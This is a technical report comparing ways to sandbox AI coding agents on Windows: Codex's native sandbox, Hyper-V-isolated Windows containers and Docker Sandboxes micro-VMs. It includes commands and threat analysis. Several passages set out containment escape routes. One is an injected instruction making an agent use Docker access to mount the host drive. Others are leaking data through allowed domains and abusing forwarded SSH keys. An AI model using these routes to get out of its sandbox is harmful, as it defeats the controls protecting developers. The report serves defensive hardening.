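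### Windows Home

Wiesen calls the absence of Windows Sandbox from Windows Home a "fundamental product problem". It was one for OpenAI, because a company that wants to protect all its Windows users can't make its only sandbox depend on a feature that many of them lack.

This is a good reason not to rely on Windows Sandbox alone, but a less convincing reason to leave it out altogether. OpenAI already maintains two versions of its Windows sandbox. The stronger one needs an administrator's approval during setup because it creates user accounts and firewall rules. If setup fails, Codex can fall back to the weaker one, which tries to keep programs offline mainly by giving them false network settings, so a program that ignores those settings can still connect.

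According to OpenAI's documentation, company policies are a common cause of such failures. These policies may block new accounts or firewall changes, or prevent the new accounts from running programs. Companies usually have Pro or Enterprise editions of Windows, which include Windows Sandbox, so OpenAI could have offered it to some of the people who cannot use its best protection. A strict company might block Windows Sandbox as well, and OpenAI would also have had to test and support a third system.

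| Reason | Any virtual machine | Windows Sandbox in particular | A product for every Windows user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the user's actual code | Sharing a folder solves most of it | Mapped folders do this | Users expect edits to appear immediately |
| Use the user's tools and environment | Applies to all | Worse, because nothing installed remains | Projects vary too much for one prepared kit |
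| Setup | Mostly once | Every session | Users won't write their own scripts |
| Bridge to the host | Needed if the agent stays on the host | Harder, because commands return no output | OpenAI would have to maintain it |
| No Home edition | Does not apply to all; WSL2 runs on Home | Applies | Rules it out as the only sandbox |

### What OpenAI built instead

Codex runs each command on the user's real Windows system under a separate local account, with a restricted identity that can write only to approved folders. Firewall rules block that account's internet access unless the user allows a command to go online. This design lets Codex use the developer's tools directly, but OpenAI gave up the separate kernel that Windows Sandbox provides and left most of the user's files readable.

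The broad read access was deliberate, but it caused problems on the host. By default, one Windows user can't read another's profile folder, so Codex has to grant its new accounts permission to read the developer's. A disposable guest would not have required this change to the host's permissions. The grant included the `.ssh` folder until 26 February 2026, when an OpenAI developer excluded it and a few other folders. According to the change note, copied in *Commit Graph*, this was because SSH rejects keys that other users can read.

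The best argument for OpenAI's choice is that people use protection that doesn't interrupt their work. A user whose build fails because the guest lacks a tool may give up on the sandbox and turn on full access, which leaves them less protected than a lighter sandbox would. Most of the deletions OpenAI investigated in July 2026 happened in sessions with full access and no sandbox. OpenAI's lighter sandbox would probably have stopped many of them by blocking writes outside the project.

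Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, has a sandbox that, like OpenAI's, lets the agent work freely until it needs something outside the sandbox. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that agents in Cursor's sandbox stopped for the user 40% less often than agents outside it. A virtual machine can also reduce approvals, but only if it contains what the agent needs.

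The case for a virtual machine is strongest when the agent installs packages that nobody has checked. Suppose Codex needs to run `npm install` and the user lets it go online. A malicious install script could then read the user's client documents, other projects and any passwords in plain text files, and send them to an attacker. If the script also contained an attack on the Windows kernel, it could take over the whole computer. In a well-configured Windows Sandbox, the same script would have access to a copy of one project and an API key with a low spending limit.

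If an agent tries to erase the D: drive by mistake, OpenAI's write restriction should stop it about as well as a virtual machine would. The virtual machine mainly adds protection against theft and kernel attacks, so its value depends on how much untrusted code the agent runs.

### When one developer could decide otherwise

OpenAI had to choose a sandbox for Codex without knowing its users' computers or projects. An individual developer knows both, so someone with Windows Pro doesn't need Windows Sandbox to run on Windows Home, and someone who works mainly on one JavaScript project can write a setup script once and reuse it for months.

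Such a developer could reasonably choose Windows Sandbox to examine an unfamiliar repository, because the agent has to install the project's packages and run its tests before anyone knows whether the code is safe. The work doesn't require the developer's own database or logins, so it is better to keep them out of reach. If Codex runs entirely inside the guest, the developer can even turn on full access there, because the agent can't read or change anything on the host except the folders the developer has mapped.

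Unattended jobs are also good candidates for Windows Sandbox. If an agent spends the night upgrading 40 packages, a few minutes of setup barely matter, and nobody is available to approve commands. The developer can check the patch in the morning and discard the sandbox. The job still has to work within the sandbox's limits, such as allowing only one session at a time.

OpenAI's reasons apply fully to a developer who works interactively on a large Windows program all day. The agent needs the same heavy build tools every time, and perhaps a local database or a connected device. With Windows Sandbox, the developer would have to rebuild this environment daily, and it still could not include everything the agent needs.

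### What OpenAI and other makers did next

OpenAI has since reopened part of its decision. In September 2026, Codex developers added MXC, rather than Windows Sandbox, as an optional sandbox on Windows. Navigara's *iceweasel-oai* (2026), which lists one Codex developer's changes, shows that the developer connected MXC to command execution on 13 September. Nine days later, the developer added a setting, off by default, that makes Codex prefer MXC on computers that support it.

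The choice of MXC is surprising because its standard sandbox on Windows builds largely on AppContainer, which OpenAI had found too narrow. Holmwood describes how MXC works around this by creating the permissions for each command from a policy, so the agent doesn't have to be an app with one fixed list of permissions. That probably made the technology more useful to OpenAI. The published change notes don't mention MXC's Windows Sandbox option.

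Microsoft has not promoted Windows Sandbox for coding agents either, and its June 2026 announcement does not mention the feature. In that announcement, Microsoft recommended process isolation, which shares the host's kernel, for coding agents because developers need quick responses. It proposed micro-VMs for agents that handle sensitive data or run untrusted code from outside. These categories overlap, since a coding agent that installs packages from the internet regularly runs untrusted code.

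Google used an approach that OpenAI had rejected. According to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, its command-line agent can run natively on Windows by marking the files and folders it needs to write to as low-trust. The marks remain after the session, and the user has to remove them by hand. Marking files this way lets the agent work on a developer's real files without a virtual machine, but it weakens the project's permissions, which was Wiesen's concern. Google also supports containers through Docker or Podman, but not Windows Sandbox.

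In *Request for official clarification on Windows sandbox support*, a forum user of Google's Antigravity quotes the error "sandboxing is not supported on Windows" and asks whether Google plans to support it or offer a workaround. The user complains that earlier reports received no clear response. The post concerns sandboxing on Windows in general, not Microsoft's Windows Sandbox. None of these companies appears to have publicly answered a request for Windows Sandbox itself.

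Cursor's first solution on Windows was to run its Linux sandbox in WSL2. Betts and colleagues explain that most Windows sandboxing tools are better suited to browsers than to general developer tools, and say that Cursor is working with Microsoft on alternatives. Cursor had rejected virtual machines on macOS because of their startup delay and memory use, but it accepted one on Windows, presumably because WSL2 was already available and could run its existing sandbox.

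Lighter sandboxes can also fail to find a developer's tools, so sharing the host's system reduces setup problems but doesn't eliminate them. In August 2026 a Cursor user reported that the agent's sandbox looked for Playwright, a browser-testing tool, in an empty temporary folder and kept reinstalling its browsers, even though the computer already had working copies. The bug report on Cursor's forum shows Windows folder paths throughout, which suggests that Cursor now also has a native Windows sandbox.

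Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* points Claude Code users who want a ready-made virtual machine to Docker Sandboxes and does not mention Windows Sandbox. It rates the setup effort as high for virtual machines and as low or minimal for Claude Code's built-in sandbox on other systems.

Another Anthropic product, Cowork, is the company's strongest challenge to OpenAI's reasoning. Cowork is an agent for general work with a user's files. It keeps the agent and its file tools on the host but runs shell commands and any code the model writes in a Linux virtual machine. On Windows, Hyper-V isolates that virtual machine, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*. Anthropic therefore built a bridge between host and guest and shipped it to ordinary users. Because Anthropic uses its own Linux system instead of Windows Sandbox, it can prepare the tools in advance,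 but the guest can't run a Windows compiler or test a Windows program.

This design has other drawbacks for users. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude Desktop for Windows* lists an administrator installation, an extra Windows feature and a restart among the requirements, and Cowork can't run on a virtual desktop that lacks nested virtualization. In June 2026, Neowin's *Claude on Windows is eating up massive amounts of RAM* reported complaints about a hidden 1.8 GB virtual machine. Security software on the host can't inspect the virtual machine, so Anthropic now offers companies a test version that runs their monitoring software inside it.

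It is unclear whether Cowork works on Windows Home. Anthropic's deployment guide requires only Virtual Machine Platform, a Windows feature that Home includes. *What System Software Is Compatible With Claude Cowork?*, a software vendor's blog post, says Cowork also needs a Hyper-V management service that Home lacks. If that is correct, Anthropic accepted a limitation that OpenAI considered a fundamental problem.

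## Windows containers with Hyper-V isolation

Windows containers remove most of the repeated setup that makes Windows Sandbox awkward for coding agents. The developer installs the tools once in an image, which is a read-only package of files. Docker, a program for running containers, then starts every session from that image. With Hyper-V isolation, each container also gets its own kernel. However, Windows containers have no desktop, and the developer has more software to install and keep up to date.

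### One image, two kinds of isolation

The developer chooses the isolation when starting a container, not when building the image, according to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about containers*. Both of these commands open a command prompt in the same image:

```
docker run -it --isolation=process mcr.microsoft.com/windows/servercore:ltsc2022 cmd
docker run -it --isolation=hyperv mcr.microsoft.com/windows/servercore:ltsc2022 cmd
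```

Process isolation runs the container's command prompt on the host's kernel. Hyper-V isolation starts a small virtual machine with its own kernel and creates the container inside it.

Microsoft's *Isolation Modes* shows the difference by running the network tool `ping` in a container and looking for it on the host. With process isolation, `ping` appears in the host's process list with the same process ID, 3964, as inside the container. With Hyper-V isolation, the host lists only `vmwp`, the process that runs the virtual machine.

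Security software on the host can monitor little of what an agent starts in a Hyper-V-isolated container, as with Windows Sandbox. Microsoft doesn't support running Windows Defender inside a container either, according to its *Support policy for Windows Server containers in on-premises scenarios*.

If the developer leaves out the `--isolation` option, the result depends on the host. Docker uses Hyper-V isolation by default on Windows 11 Pro and Enterprise, but process isolation on Windows Server. A script that gives an agent its own kernel on a laptop could therefore run the agent on the host's kernel when someone moves the script to a build server. It is safest to write the option out every time. To check a running container, the developer can use this command from Microsoft's *Windows container version compatibility*, with the container's name at the end:

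```
docker inspect --format='{{json .HostConfig.Isolation}}' agent
```

Neither mode protects what the developer deliberately shares. Docker can give a container access to host folders, network ports, some devices and named pipes, which are channels that Windows programs use to exchange messages. Docker receives commands through one of these pipes. A container with access to it could make Docker start another container with the whole C: drive mapped into it, so an agent's container should never have access to that pipe.

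### Administrators inside a container

In both its servicing criteria and its guidance on container security, Microsoft treats only Hyper-V-isolated containers as a security boundary. According to the guidance, a container lacks a robust boundary if its design lets an administrator's process inside it interact with the host. With process isolation, developers must assume that an administrator in the container can carry out any attack that an administrator on the host could.

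If an ordinary user's process can escape a process-isolated container and reach the host, Microsoft investigates the flaw under its security criteria. Microsoft considers an escape that requires an administrator's process a non-security bug and fixes it through normal servicing, which could leave a known escape open for longer.

A Windows container runs its programs as `ContainerAdministrator` unless the image or the developer specifies another account. This is a particular concern for coding agents because an agent with that account can install system-wide software and change settings, and so can any package it installs.

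The alternative is `ContainerUser`, an account Microsoft designed for programs that don't need administrator rights. Microsoft strongly recommends it for containers on shared computers but warns that it still doesn't provide a robust boundary. In April 2021, James Forshaw of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, reported that `ContainerUser` had a privilege Microsoft treats as equivalent to administrator rights. Microsoft had fixed four flaws from his research the month before, but `ContainerUser` is still a poor substitute for a separate kernel.

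Forshaw explains that with Hyper-V isolation, an attacker who uses a kernel flaw to escape the container reaches only the virtual machine around it. To reach the host, the attacker must also escape the virtual machine, using a flaw like those Microsoft fixed in the summer of 2026.

An agent that needs to install system software can therefore reasonably run as an administrator in a Hyper-V-isolated container. `ContainerUser` still helps limit accidents, since an agent that can't write to `C:\Windows` or the tools folder is less likely to break its own environment halfway through a task.

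### An image with Git, Node.js and the agent

The following example uses Claude Code and the small JavaScript project from the Windows Sandbox configuration, and may need some adjustment. Claude Code runs on ordinary Windows, but *OS-Bench* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well agents move code between Linux and Windows, reports that Claude Code did not support running in Windows containers. The developer should therefore test a short session before relying on this arrangement.

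The `C:\AgentBox\kit` folder already contains portable copies of Git and Node.js and an installed copy of the agent. The developer adds a text file named `Dockerfile`, which lists the steps for building the image:

```dockerfile
FROM mcr.microsoft.com/windows/servercore:ltsc2022
COPY git C:/tools/git
COPY node C:/tools/node
COPY agent C:/tools/agent
RUN setx /M PATH "C:\tools\git\cmd;C:\tools\node;C:\tools\agent\node_modules\.bin;%PATH%"
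RUN git config --system --add safe.directory "*"
USER ContainerUser
CMD ["powershell"]
```

The first line sets the base image to Microsoft's Server Core, a version of Windows Server without a desktop. The next four lines copy in the tools and make them available from any folder. The `git config` line turns off Git's ownership check, which could block work in the shared folder. The last two lines make each session run as `ContainerUser` and open PowerShell.

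The file copies the three folders by name because the kit also contains `key.txt`, which holds the API key. Copying the whole kit would put the key in the image, where it would remain after Docker deleted every container.

The developer builds the image once:

```powershell
docker build -t agent-box C:\AgentBox\kit
```

For each session, the developer needs the Git bundle in `C:\AgentBox\source` and a folder named `C:\AgentBox\work`, which is empty the first time. These commands load the key and start the container:

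```powershell
$env:ANTHROPIC_API_KEY = (Get-Content C:\AgentBox\kit\key.txt -Raw).Trim()
docker run -it --rm --isolation=hyperv -m 8g -e ANTHROPIC_API_KEY -v C:\AgentBox\source:C:\source:ro -v C:\AgentBox\work:C:\work agent-box
```

The `-it` option connects the container to the developer's terminal on the host, so the developer can type to the agent and read its replies. `--rm` tells Docker to delete the container when the session ends. `-m` sets the memory limit, and `-e` passes the key to the container without saving it in the image. Each `-v` option mounts a host folder in the container as a volume. The source folder is read-only and the work folder is writable.

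At the PowerShell prompt in the container, the developer clones the project and starts the agent:

```powershell
git clone -b main C:\source\app.bundle C:\work\app
cd C:\work\app
claude
```

When the task is done, the developer writes a patch to `C:\work\change.patch` using the Git commands from the Windows Sandbox example, types `exit`, and reviews the patch on the host.

### What remains after the session

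While a container runs, Docker leaves its image unchanged and records every change in a writable layer on top. Quarkslab, a security company that traced how Windows creates a container, found that Windows makes a virtual disk called `sandbox.vhdx` for this layer. Deleting the container deletes the layer but not the image or the volumes.

| Where it is | What it contains in this example | After `exit` |
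|---|---|---|
| Image | Windows, Git, Node.js and the agent | Remains unchanged for the next session |
| Volume | The agent's clone, the project's npm packages and the patch | Remains on the host, including anything malicious |
| Writable layer | Session history, temporary files and any other tools the agent installed | Docker deletes it |

The next morning, the developer runs the same `docker run` command, opens `C:\work\app` and continues. The tools are ready, and the project's packages are still in its `node_modules` folder.

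The time savings are greater for tools that Windows Sandbox handles badly. A C++ developer can install Visual Studio Build Tools in the image and sit through the long installation only once, or once per update. If an agent needs another tool, the developer should add it to the Dockerfile, since anything the agent installs outside the project disappears with the writable layer.

However, a volume makes the environment less disposable. A malicious package in `node_modules` runs again whenever the project uses it. The clone may also contain a planted Git hook or editor task, so the developer shouldn't run Git or open an editor in `C:\AgentBox\work\app` on the host. For a job with unfamiliar packages, it is better to clone the project into the writable layer and copy out only the patch, as in the Windows Sandbox example.

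A developer can keep the session history by copying it to the work folder before exiting. Leaving out `--rm` also keeps it, because Docker then saves the stopped container and can restart it, but any hostile changes from the session remain too.

### Sending commands from the host

Docker also solves the main problem with running commands in Windows Sandbox from the host, because `docker exec` returns a program's output as well as its exit code and can pass input to it. This example starts a container without a network connection, runs the project's tests in it and then deletes it:

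```powershell
docker run -dit --rm --name tests --isolation=hyperv --network none -v C:\AgentBox\work:C:\work agent-box cmd
docker exec -w C:\work\app tests node --test
docker rm -f tests
```

Because the agent stays on the host, it doesn't matter whether it supports Windows containers, and no desktop window has to stay open.

Letting the agent call Docker directly is dangerous. To use Windows containers, an ordinary Windows account must belong to the `docker-users` group. Docker warns that membership is equivalent to administrator rights on the host, because anyone who can give Docker commands can start a container with access to any host folder. An injected instruction could make the agent start such a container. The harness should therefore call a small wrapper program that always uses the same container and folders, and the agent should have no other shell on the host.

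### Network access

Each Windows container has its own network compartment and can get an address in several ways, according to Packt's *Windows Server containers and Hyper-V containers*, a chapter of an older handbook. Containers usually use network address translation (NAT), which gives them a private address and lets them reach the internet through the host's connection. A container can also have its own address on the local network, like a separate computer. Other machines can then reach the container more easily, though an agent rarely needs this.

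An agent inside the container needs NAT to contact a cloud model. This network access carries the same risks as in Windows Sandbox, and limiting it to the model provider's address again requires a proxy and firewall rules. The `--network none` option removes network access, but then the agent must run on the host and the project's packages must already be available.

### Windows editions and version matching

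Windows containers require Windows 11 Pro or Enterprise. Docker doesn't support them on Home or Education, although Education can run Windows Sandbox. Hyper-V must be turned on. Microsoft doesn't support containers inside a virtual machine hosted on Windows 11, so a developer who works on a virtual desktop needs a Windows Server host to get Microsoft's support.

The Windows version in the image also matters because programs in a Windows container depend closely on the kernel they run on. For years, a process-isolated container had to match the host's version. Microsoft has since made the interface between programs and the kernel more stable, as its *Portability for containers* describes, so some older images can now run with process isolation on newer hosts, but images newer than the host still can't.

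Hyper-V isolation avoids most of these problems because the virtual machine uses a kernel that matches the image. For example, an agent on Windows 11 can test a program on Windows Server 2019, which Windows Sandbox can't do. However, images based on Windows Server 2025 require Windows 11 24H2 or later. Some Hyper-V-isolated containers also failed to start in April 2025 because the image and the virtual machine around it had different updates. Microsoft fixed this with *Windows Server containers for April 2025 (Out-of-band)* (2025).

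Windows Update doesn't update images. Microsoft (2026) rebuilds its base images every month, because a container can't install Windows updates in place. The developer then has to rebuild the agent's image:

```powershell
docker build --pull -t agent-box C:\AgentBox\kit
```

The `--pull` option downloads the latest base image first. If the developer skips this step for months, the agent runs on an old guest system with known flaws. The hypervisor is part of the host, so it still gets fixes through Windows Update. The risk is greatest when both the guest and the hypervisor are out of date.

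### Image sizes and missing tools

The choice of base image largely determines the download size and which tools work. The disk sizes below come from *Nano Server x Server Core x Server*, a Microsoft blog post (ViniciusApolinario, 2021). The first two download sizes come from Directions on Microsoft (2024), an analyst firm, and the third comes from Microsoft's *Overview of Windows Container base images*. The overview doesn't specify whether its figure is the compressed size, but the much larger disk size suggests that it is. Sizes change a little with each monthly update.

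| Base image | Download | On disk | Suitable for | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Server | Under 100 MB | About 290 MB | New .NET, Node.js or Python programs | PowerShell and many Windows components |
| Server Core | Just over 1 GB | 4.8 GB | Most command-line development tools | Desktop and some graphics libraries |
| Server | 3.1 GB | 11.2 GB | Programs that need more Windows features or a graphics processor | Desktop |

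Server Core is a safer starting point than Nano Server for an agent that may need to run many different tools. Nano Server is small and runs Node.js, which suits a JavaScript agent, but it lacks PowerShell, which agents on Windows often use, and Windows Management Instrumentation, which many scripts use to query the system. Older versions of Nano Server also couldn't run 32-bit programs. The 2025 version can if the developer adds an optional component (Akarsh, 2025, *Announcing Public Preview of Window Server 2025 on Azure Kubernetes Service*).

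Some programs fail even on Server Core because a Windows library is missing. Microsoft advises against copying libraries from the host, which can make a program malfunction, and suggests trying a larger base image instead.

None of these images has a desktop. The Server image includes the functions that programs use to create windows and buttons, so some automated interface tests work there, but nobody can see the result on a screen. An agent can compile a Windows desktop application in a container and run its command-line tests. The agent needs Windows Sandbox or an ordinary virtual machine to open the application and check its layout, or to click through an installer.

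### Memory and start time

Microsoft's published minimums for Server Core are 50 MB of memory with process isolation, and 325 MB plus a 1 GB paging file with Hyper-V isolation. These figures are for Windows Server 2016 images and cover only basic commands such as listing a folder, so they are useful mainly for showing how much memory the second kernel adds. A compiler or test suite usually needs far more than either.

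On client versions of Windows, Docker has given a Hyper-V-isolated container only 1 GB of memory by default, so some builds may run out even when the host has plenty. The example raises the limit to 8 GB with `-m 8g`.

Unlike Windows Sandbox, Docker can run several containers at once, so each agent can have its own. Microsoft's licence allows an unlimited number on Windows Pro and Enterprise for development and testing, but only two with Hyper-V isolation on Windows Server Standard. Hyper-V-isolated containers share some memory with one another. Microsoft says this lets a host with 512 MB free run several Server Core containers, but the agents' own programs will use most of the memory.

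Microsoft says that process-isolated containers start faster than Hyper-V-isolated ones but publishes no current startup times for either mode. The best historical account, a 2017 article in Microsoft's former developer magazine, MSDN Magazine, reports that process-isolated containers took seven to eight seconds to start when Microsoft began working on startup time around 2015, and less than a second within a year. The article doesn't name the hardware or give a time for Hyper-V isolation.

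The article also explains that Microsoft made the virtual machines start faster by cloning a prepared machine instead of starting each one from nothing. A running copy of Windows is ordinarily difficult to clone because it has its own computer name and identity, which are hard to change without a restart. This didn't matter for a machine that only held a container, because the container brings its own name and identity. Microsoft also let the machines share memory so that more of them would fit on one computer. Those were the techniques in 2017, and Microsoft now describes the machine only as "highly optimized".

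A developer can measure the start time on a particular computer:

```powershell
Measure-Command { docker run --rm --isolation=hyperv agent-box cmd /c exit }
```

The second run is a better guide to startup time, since the first may include extra work. A reasonable estimate is a few seconds. Microsoft says Hyper-V isolation also slows some network, disk and processor operations during the session, but doesn't say by how much.

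### Support for Docker on Windows 11

Microsoft supports Hyper-V-isolated containers and its own base images on Windows 11 Pro and Enterprise, but it doesn't support Docker Desktop, the program most developers use to run these containers. It refers questions about Docker Desktop to Docker or its community forum. If a container fails to start, the developer may have to work out which company's software is at fault before getting help.

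Docker Desktop also treats Windows containers as a secondary use. Its recommended installation, for a single user, can't run them. The developer needs the all-users installation, which requires an administrator and adds a privileged background service, and then has to select "Switch to Windows containers" from a menu. Docker offers an installation option that disables Windows containers and says that doing so can improve security. So even if an agent's container is well isolated from the host, the software that manages it may give attackers on the host another target.

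Companies with more than 250 employees or more than $10 million in annual revenue have to pay for Docker Desktop. Windows Sandbox comes with Windows at no extra charge.

### Use with coding agents so far

The use of Windows containers with coding agents is little documented, and the best examples come from research. *RepoLaunch* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system in which an AI agent installs a project's dependencies, compiles the project and runs its tests inside a container. On Windows, the team mostly used Server Core images with a language runtime. The image for C and C++ also had Git and Visual Studio Build Tools. When most of a project's tests pass, RepoLaunch saves the container as a new image that another agent can later start from.

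RepoLaunch built 210 of 298 Windows examples, or about 70%. About a fifth of the failures involved dependencies the agent couldn't install, and another fifth involved commands that ran out of time or memory. These results suggest that an agent can often prepare its own Windows image, but that many projects will still need a developer's help. The tests ran on computers with 16 GB of memory and limited each command to 30 minutes, so more memory or time might prevent some of the failures.

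The team also found that the agents it wanted to compare, SWE-agent, OpenHands and Claude Code, didn't support Windows containers. It wrote a simple replacement called Win-agent, which it describes as the first coding agent that can run in them. For the same reason, Jin and colleagues still had to use Win-agent for their 49 Windows tasks in October 2026.

Both projects used containers to give every agent the same repeatable test environment. They show that an agent can do real work in a Windows container, but they didn't test whether the container would protect a developer's computer from a hostile package.

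*Running Claude Code in Docker* (2026) describes how an individual developer on Windows put the agent and all its tools in an image and mapped in the project folder, mainly to keep the PC free of extra software. The post does not specify whether the container ran Windows or Linux, but Docker Desktop runs Linux containers by default.

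## Docker Sandboxes on Windows: Linux virtual machines made for agents

Docker Sandboxes, a product made for coding agents, runs each agent in its own micro-VM that runs Linux instead of Windows. It keeps an agent's tools until the user deletes the sandbox, allows several sandboxes at once and returns the output of commands. Windows Sandbox does none of this, so those limitations come from Microsoft's design, not from virtual machines in general. Other drawbacks remain in Docker's version, particularly slow access to shared files and an environment that differs from the developer's own.

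### From containers to micro-VMs

In the first preview, agents ran as containers inside Docker Desktop's virtual machine, according to Docker's *A New Approach for Coding Agent Safety* (2025). On a Windows computer, this separated them from the Windows kernel, but they shared a Linux kernel with the developer's other containers.

Agents also often need to start containers, for example to run a test database. An agent inside a container can do this only with extra privileges or access to the host's Docker service, and both weaken the container's isolation. On 30 January 2026, Docker moved Docker Sandboxes to micro-VMs on macOS and Windows, and each micro-VM has its own private Docker service (Docker, 2026).

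According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, a sandbox now contains a Linux kernel, a Docker service, the agent and a private disk. The agent can also access the project folder if the user shares it. It can get full administrator rights inside the virtual machine with `sudo`. Docker relies on the virtual machine to contain the agent, so it doesn't try to restrict what the agent installs there.

### Windows requirements and release status

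The January version was part of Docker Desktop and used Hyper-V. Docker has since deprecated it in favour of `sbx`, a command-line tool that doesn't need Docker Desktop. `sbx` uses Windows Hypervisor Platform, a feature that lets other companies' software create virtual machines on Microsoft's hypervisor.

Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor, the program that gives each guest its disks, network and other devices. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains that Firecracker, the best-known program for running micro-VMs, doesn't support Windows or macOS. An escape from a sandbox could therefore exploit a flaw in Hyper-V or in Docker's much newer code.

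Docker requires Windows 11 and a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor, which excludes Arm computers. An administrator has to turn on Windows Hypervisor Platform, but an ordinary user can then install `sbx`. Docker doesn't say which editions of Windows it supports, but Windows Home includes Hypervisor Platform, so `sbx` should work there. If it does, `sbx` avoids one of OpenAI's main objections to Windows Sandbox.

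The Windows requirements for Docker Sandboxes mention only Windows 11, not Windows 10. In *Failed to create shim task*, a thread on Docker's forum, a user could not start a sandbox even though `sbx diagnose` had passed all seven checks, and a reply pointed out the Windows 11 requirement.

Local sandboxes are free, including for commercial work, but the user must sign in to a Docker account.

The Windows version no longer appears to be experimental. Docker removed the "Early Access" label from most of its documentation without announcing a change. In *What is the current release status of Docker Sandboxes*, a forum helper who had asked someone at Docker reported that `sbx` was "not experimental and generally stable", though some features were at an earlier stage. `sbx` is still changing quickly. It had reached version 0.54.1 by 24 November, and three releases that month could break existing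 setups (Docker, 2026). One required users to recreate some older sandboxes before using certain features.

### A session from launch to deletion

These commands install the tool and start Claude Code on a project:

```powershell
winget install -h Docker.sbx
sbx login
cd C:\Projects\app
sbx run --name app-agent claude
```

The developer may need to open a new terminal after the first command. `sbx login` opens a browser for the Docker sign-in. On the first run, the developer chooses a set of network rules. `sbx run` then downloads an image containing the agent, creates the micro-VM, shares the current folder with it and opens Claude Code in the same terminal. The agent runs without approval prompts unless the developer turns them on.

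The developer types to the agent in a terminal, as if it were running on Windows, with no remote desktop window. From another terminal, `sbx exec` runs a command in the guest and prints the output, which `wsb exec` can't do. Editors such as VS Code and Cursor have been able to connect to a sandbox over SSH since July 2026. Pasting text works normally, but pasting screenshots is off by default because it requires letting the guest read images from the host's clipboard.

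Some outside evidence suggests that Docker's sandboxes are comparatively easy to use. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five sandboxes for coding agents on macOS, but did not test them on Windows. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, the paper's own system, each passed 19 of 23 tests of what a user could do, while the other three passed 12.

At the end of the day, the developer can stop the sandbox and resume it the next morning:

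```powershell
sbx stop app-agent
sbx run --name app-agent
```

The installed packages, container images and agent history are still there. When the job is finished, `sbx rm app-agent` deletes the virtual machine and everything inside it but leaves the shared project folder on the host.

A malicious package also survives a stop and restart, so a developer should create a new sandbox for each unfamiliar repository. To avoid reinstalling every tool, the developer can save a prepared sandbox as a template before running any untrusted code in it, then create new sandboxes from the template.

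Keeping several sandboxes takes up disk space because each stores its own container images, even if another sandbox already has the same ones. Docker's *Troubleshooting* gives default limits of 20 GB for the guest's main disk and another 10 GB for its Docker data. The default memory limit is half the host's memory, according to Andrew Lock, a .NET developer who tried the product on Windows in spring 2026. The earlier Docker Desktop version had a fixed 4 GB memory limit, which made it "virtually unusable" for his large projects (Lock, 2026, *Running AI agents safely in a microVM using docker sandbox*).

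### Sharing the project

The January version kept the host and guest copies of a project synchronized. In the current version, the guest reads and writes the host's actual files, according to Docker's *Architecture*, so changes appear on both sides immediately. The user can also give the agent a private clone or no project folder at all.

| Option | What the agent can read | What it can change on the host | How its work gets back |
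|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mount (the default for `sbx run`) | The project folder | The project folder | Edits appear immediately |
| Clone mode | The whole repository folder, including untracked files | Nothing in the repository | The developer fetches commits with Git |
| No project folder | No project files from the host | No project files | The developer copies files out |

A direct mount has the same weakness as a writable folder in Windows Sandbox, because the agent can leave a Git hook or build script that later runs on Windows with the developer's permissions.

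It can also expose files outside the project through hard links, which let one file appear under several paths. Changing a hard-linked file in the project changes it everywhere else it appears. The JavaScript package manager pnpm, for example, commonly uses hard links to share packages between projects, so an agent could alter a package that other projects use.

Clone mode prevents these changes. The developer starts a sandbox with `--clone`, and the agent commits its work to a copy inside the guest. While the sandbox is still running, the developer fetches the commits on the host:

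```powershell
sbx run --clone --name app-clone claude
git fetch sandbox-app-clone
```

The second command runs in another terminal, in the project folder. It downloads the commits without changing the developer's working files. This is easier than passing patches through Windows Sandbox, but less private than using a Git bundle, because the guest can also read untracked files such as `.env`.

### Network rules and credentials

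Windows Sandbox can only turn networking on or off. Docker instead sends a guest's outgoing connections through a proxy on the host, which checks each destination against a list of rules. Hostile code with administrator rights in the guest can't simply delete these rules, as it could if the firewall ran inside the guest.

The user chooses one of three starting points. Open allows general internet access, Balanced allows common development services and blocks everything else, and Locked Down blocks destinations until a rule allows them. The developer can then add exceptions and check which requests the proxy has blocked:

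```powershell
sbx policy allow network learn.microsoft.com
sbx policy log
```

A developer can also block a particular address when creating a sandbox, using `--deny-network`.

Lock found that Balanced covered package downloads but not documentation sites such as Microsoft Learn. He expected more blocked sites, so he chose Open, reasoning that the sandbox had none of his keys or private data. Open is reasonable for an open-source library but not for a company's private code, which a malicious package could upload anywhere. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, which describes a trial by the university's IT staff, recommends starting with Balanced. The staff list any extra sites in a file stored with the project, so colleagues can review each addition.

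The Balanced setting still leaves ways to leak data. The list Lock published allows all of GitHub and every address under `amazonaws.com`, where anyone can rent storage. *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026), an outside expert's article on Docker's blog, warns that an agent could put the contents of a `.env` file in a public GitHub post. A filter that checks only domains can't distinguish this from downloading code.

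Docker also uses the proxy to keep API keys out of the guest. An agent's request to its model works like this:

1. The agent sends the request with a placeholder instead of the real key.
2. The proxy checks that the network rules allow the destination.
3. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the key stored on the host and forwards the request.
4. The reply comes back through the proxy.

To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the request, so Docker sets up the guest to trust the proxy's certificate. Claude subscribers can sign in from inside the sandbox, and Docker stores the token on the host. Docker includes the proxy, which a developer using Windows Sandbox would have to build.

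Hostile code may still be able to use these credentials and the user's SSH keys while the sandbox runs. By default, Docker forwards requests from the guest to the host's SSH agent, a program that holds the user's keys and signs with them. A malicious package could use the SSH agent to authenticate to a server if the network rules allow the connection. Turning this forwarding off is safer for developers who don't need SSH in the sandbox.

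### Docker's safety claims

In *Why MicroVMs*, Docker claims that an agent has "no path back to the host", but the company's security documentation lists the shared project folder, allowed network connections and SSH requests as ways an agent can still affect the user. It also warns that local MCP servers run on the host, outside the virtual machine.

Docker has also fixed security flaws in the software around the virtual machine. In August 2026 it fixed a flaw in `sbx cp`, the command for copying files between host and guest, that could put copied files outside the intended destination (Docker (2026)). In November it blocked two more ways for file copying to reach outside a shared folder, one of them specific to Windows. These flaws could have exposed files on the host even though they didn't break the hypervisor.

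Cambridge's staff consider the micro-VM a materially stronger boundary than a container, but they still review the agent's changes before merging them. They call their recommendation provisional. Neither they nor Lock tested whether hostile code could escape.

### Start time and file access

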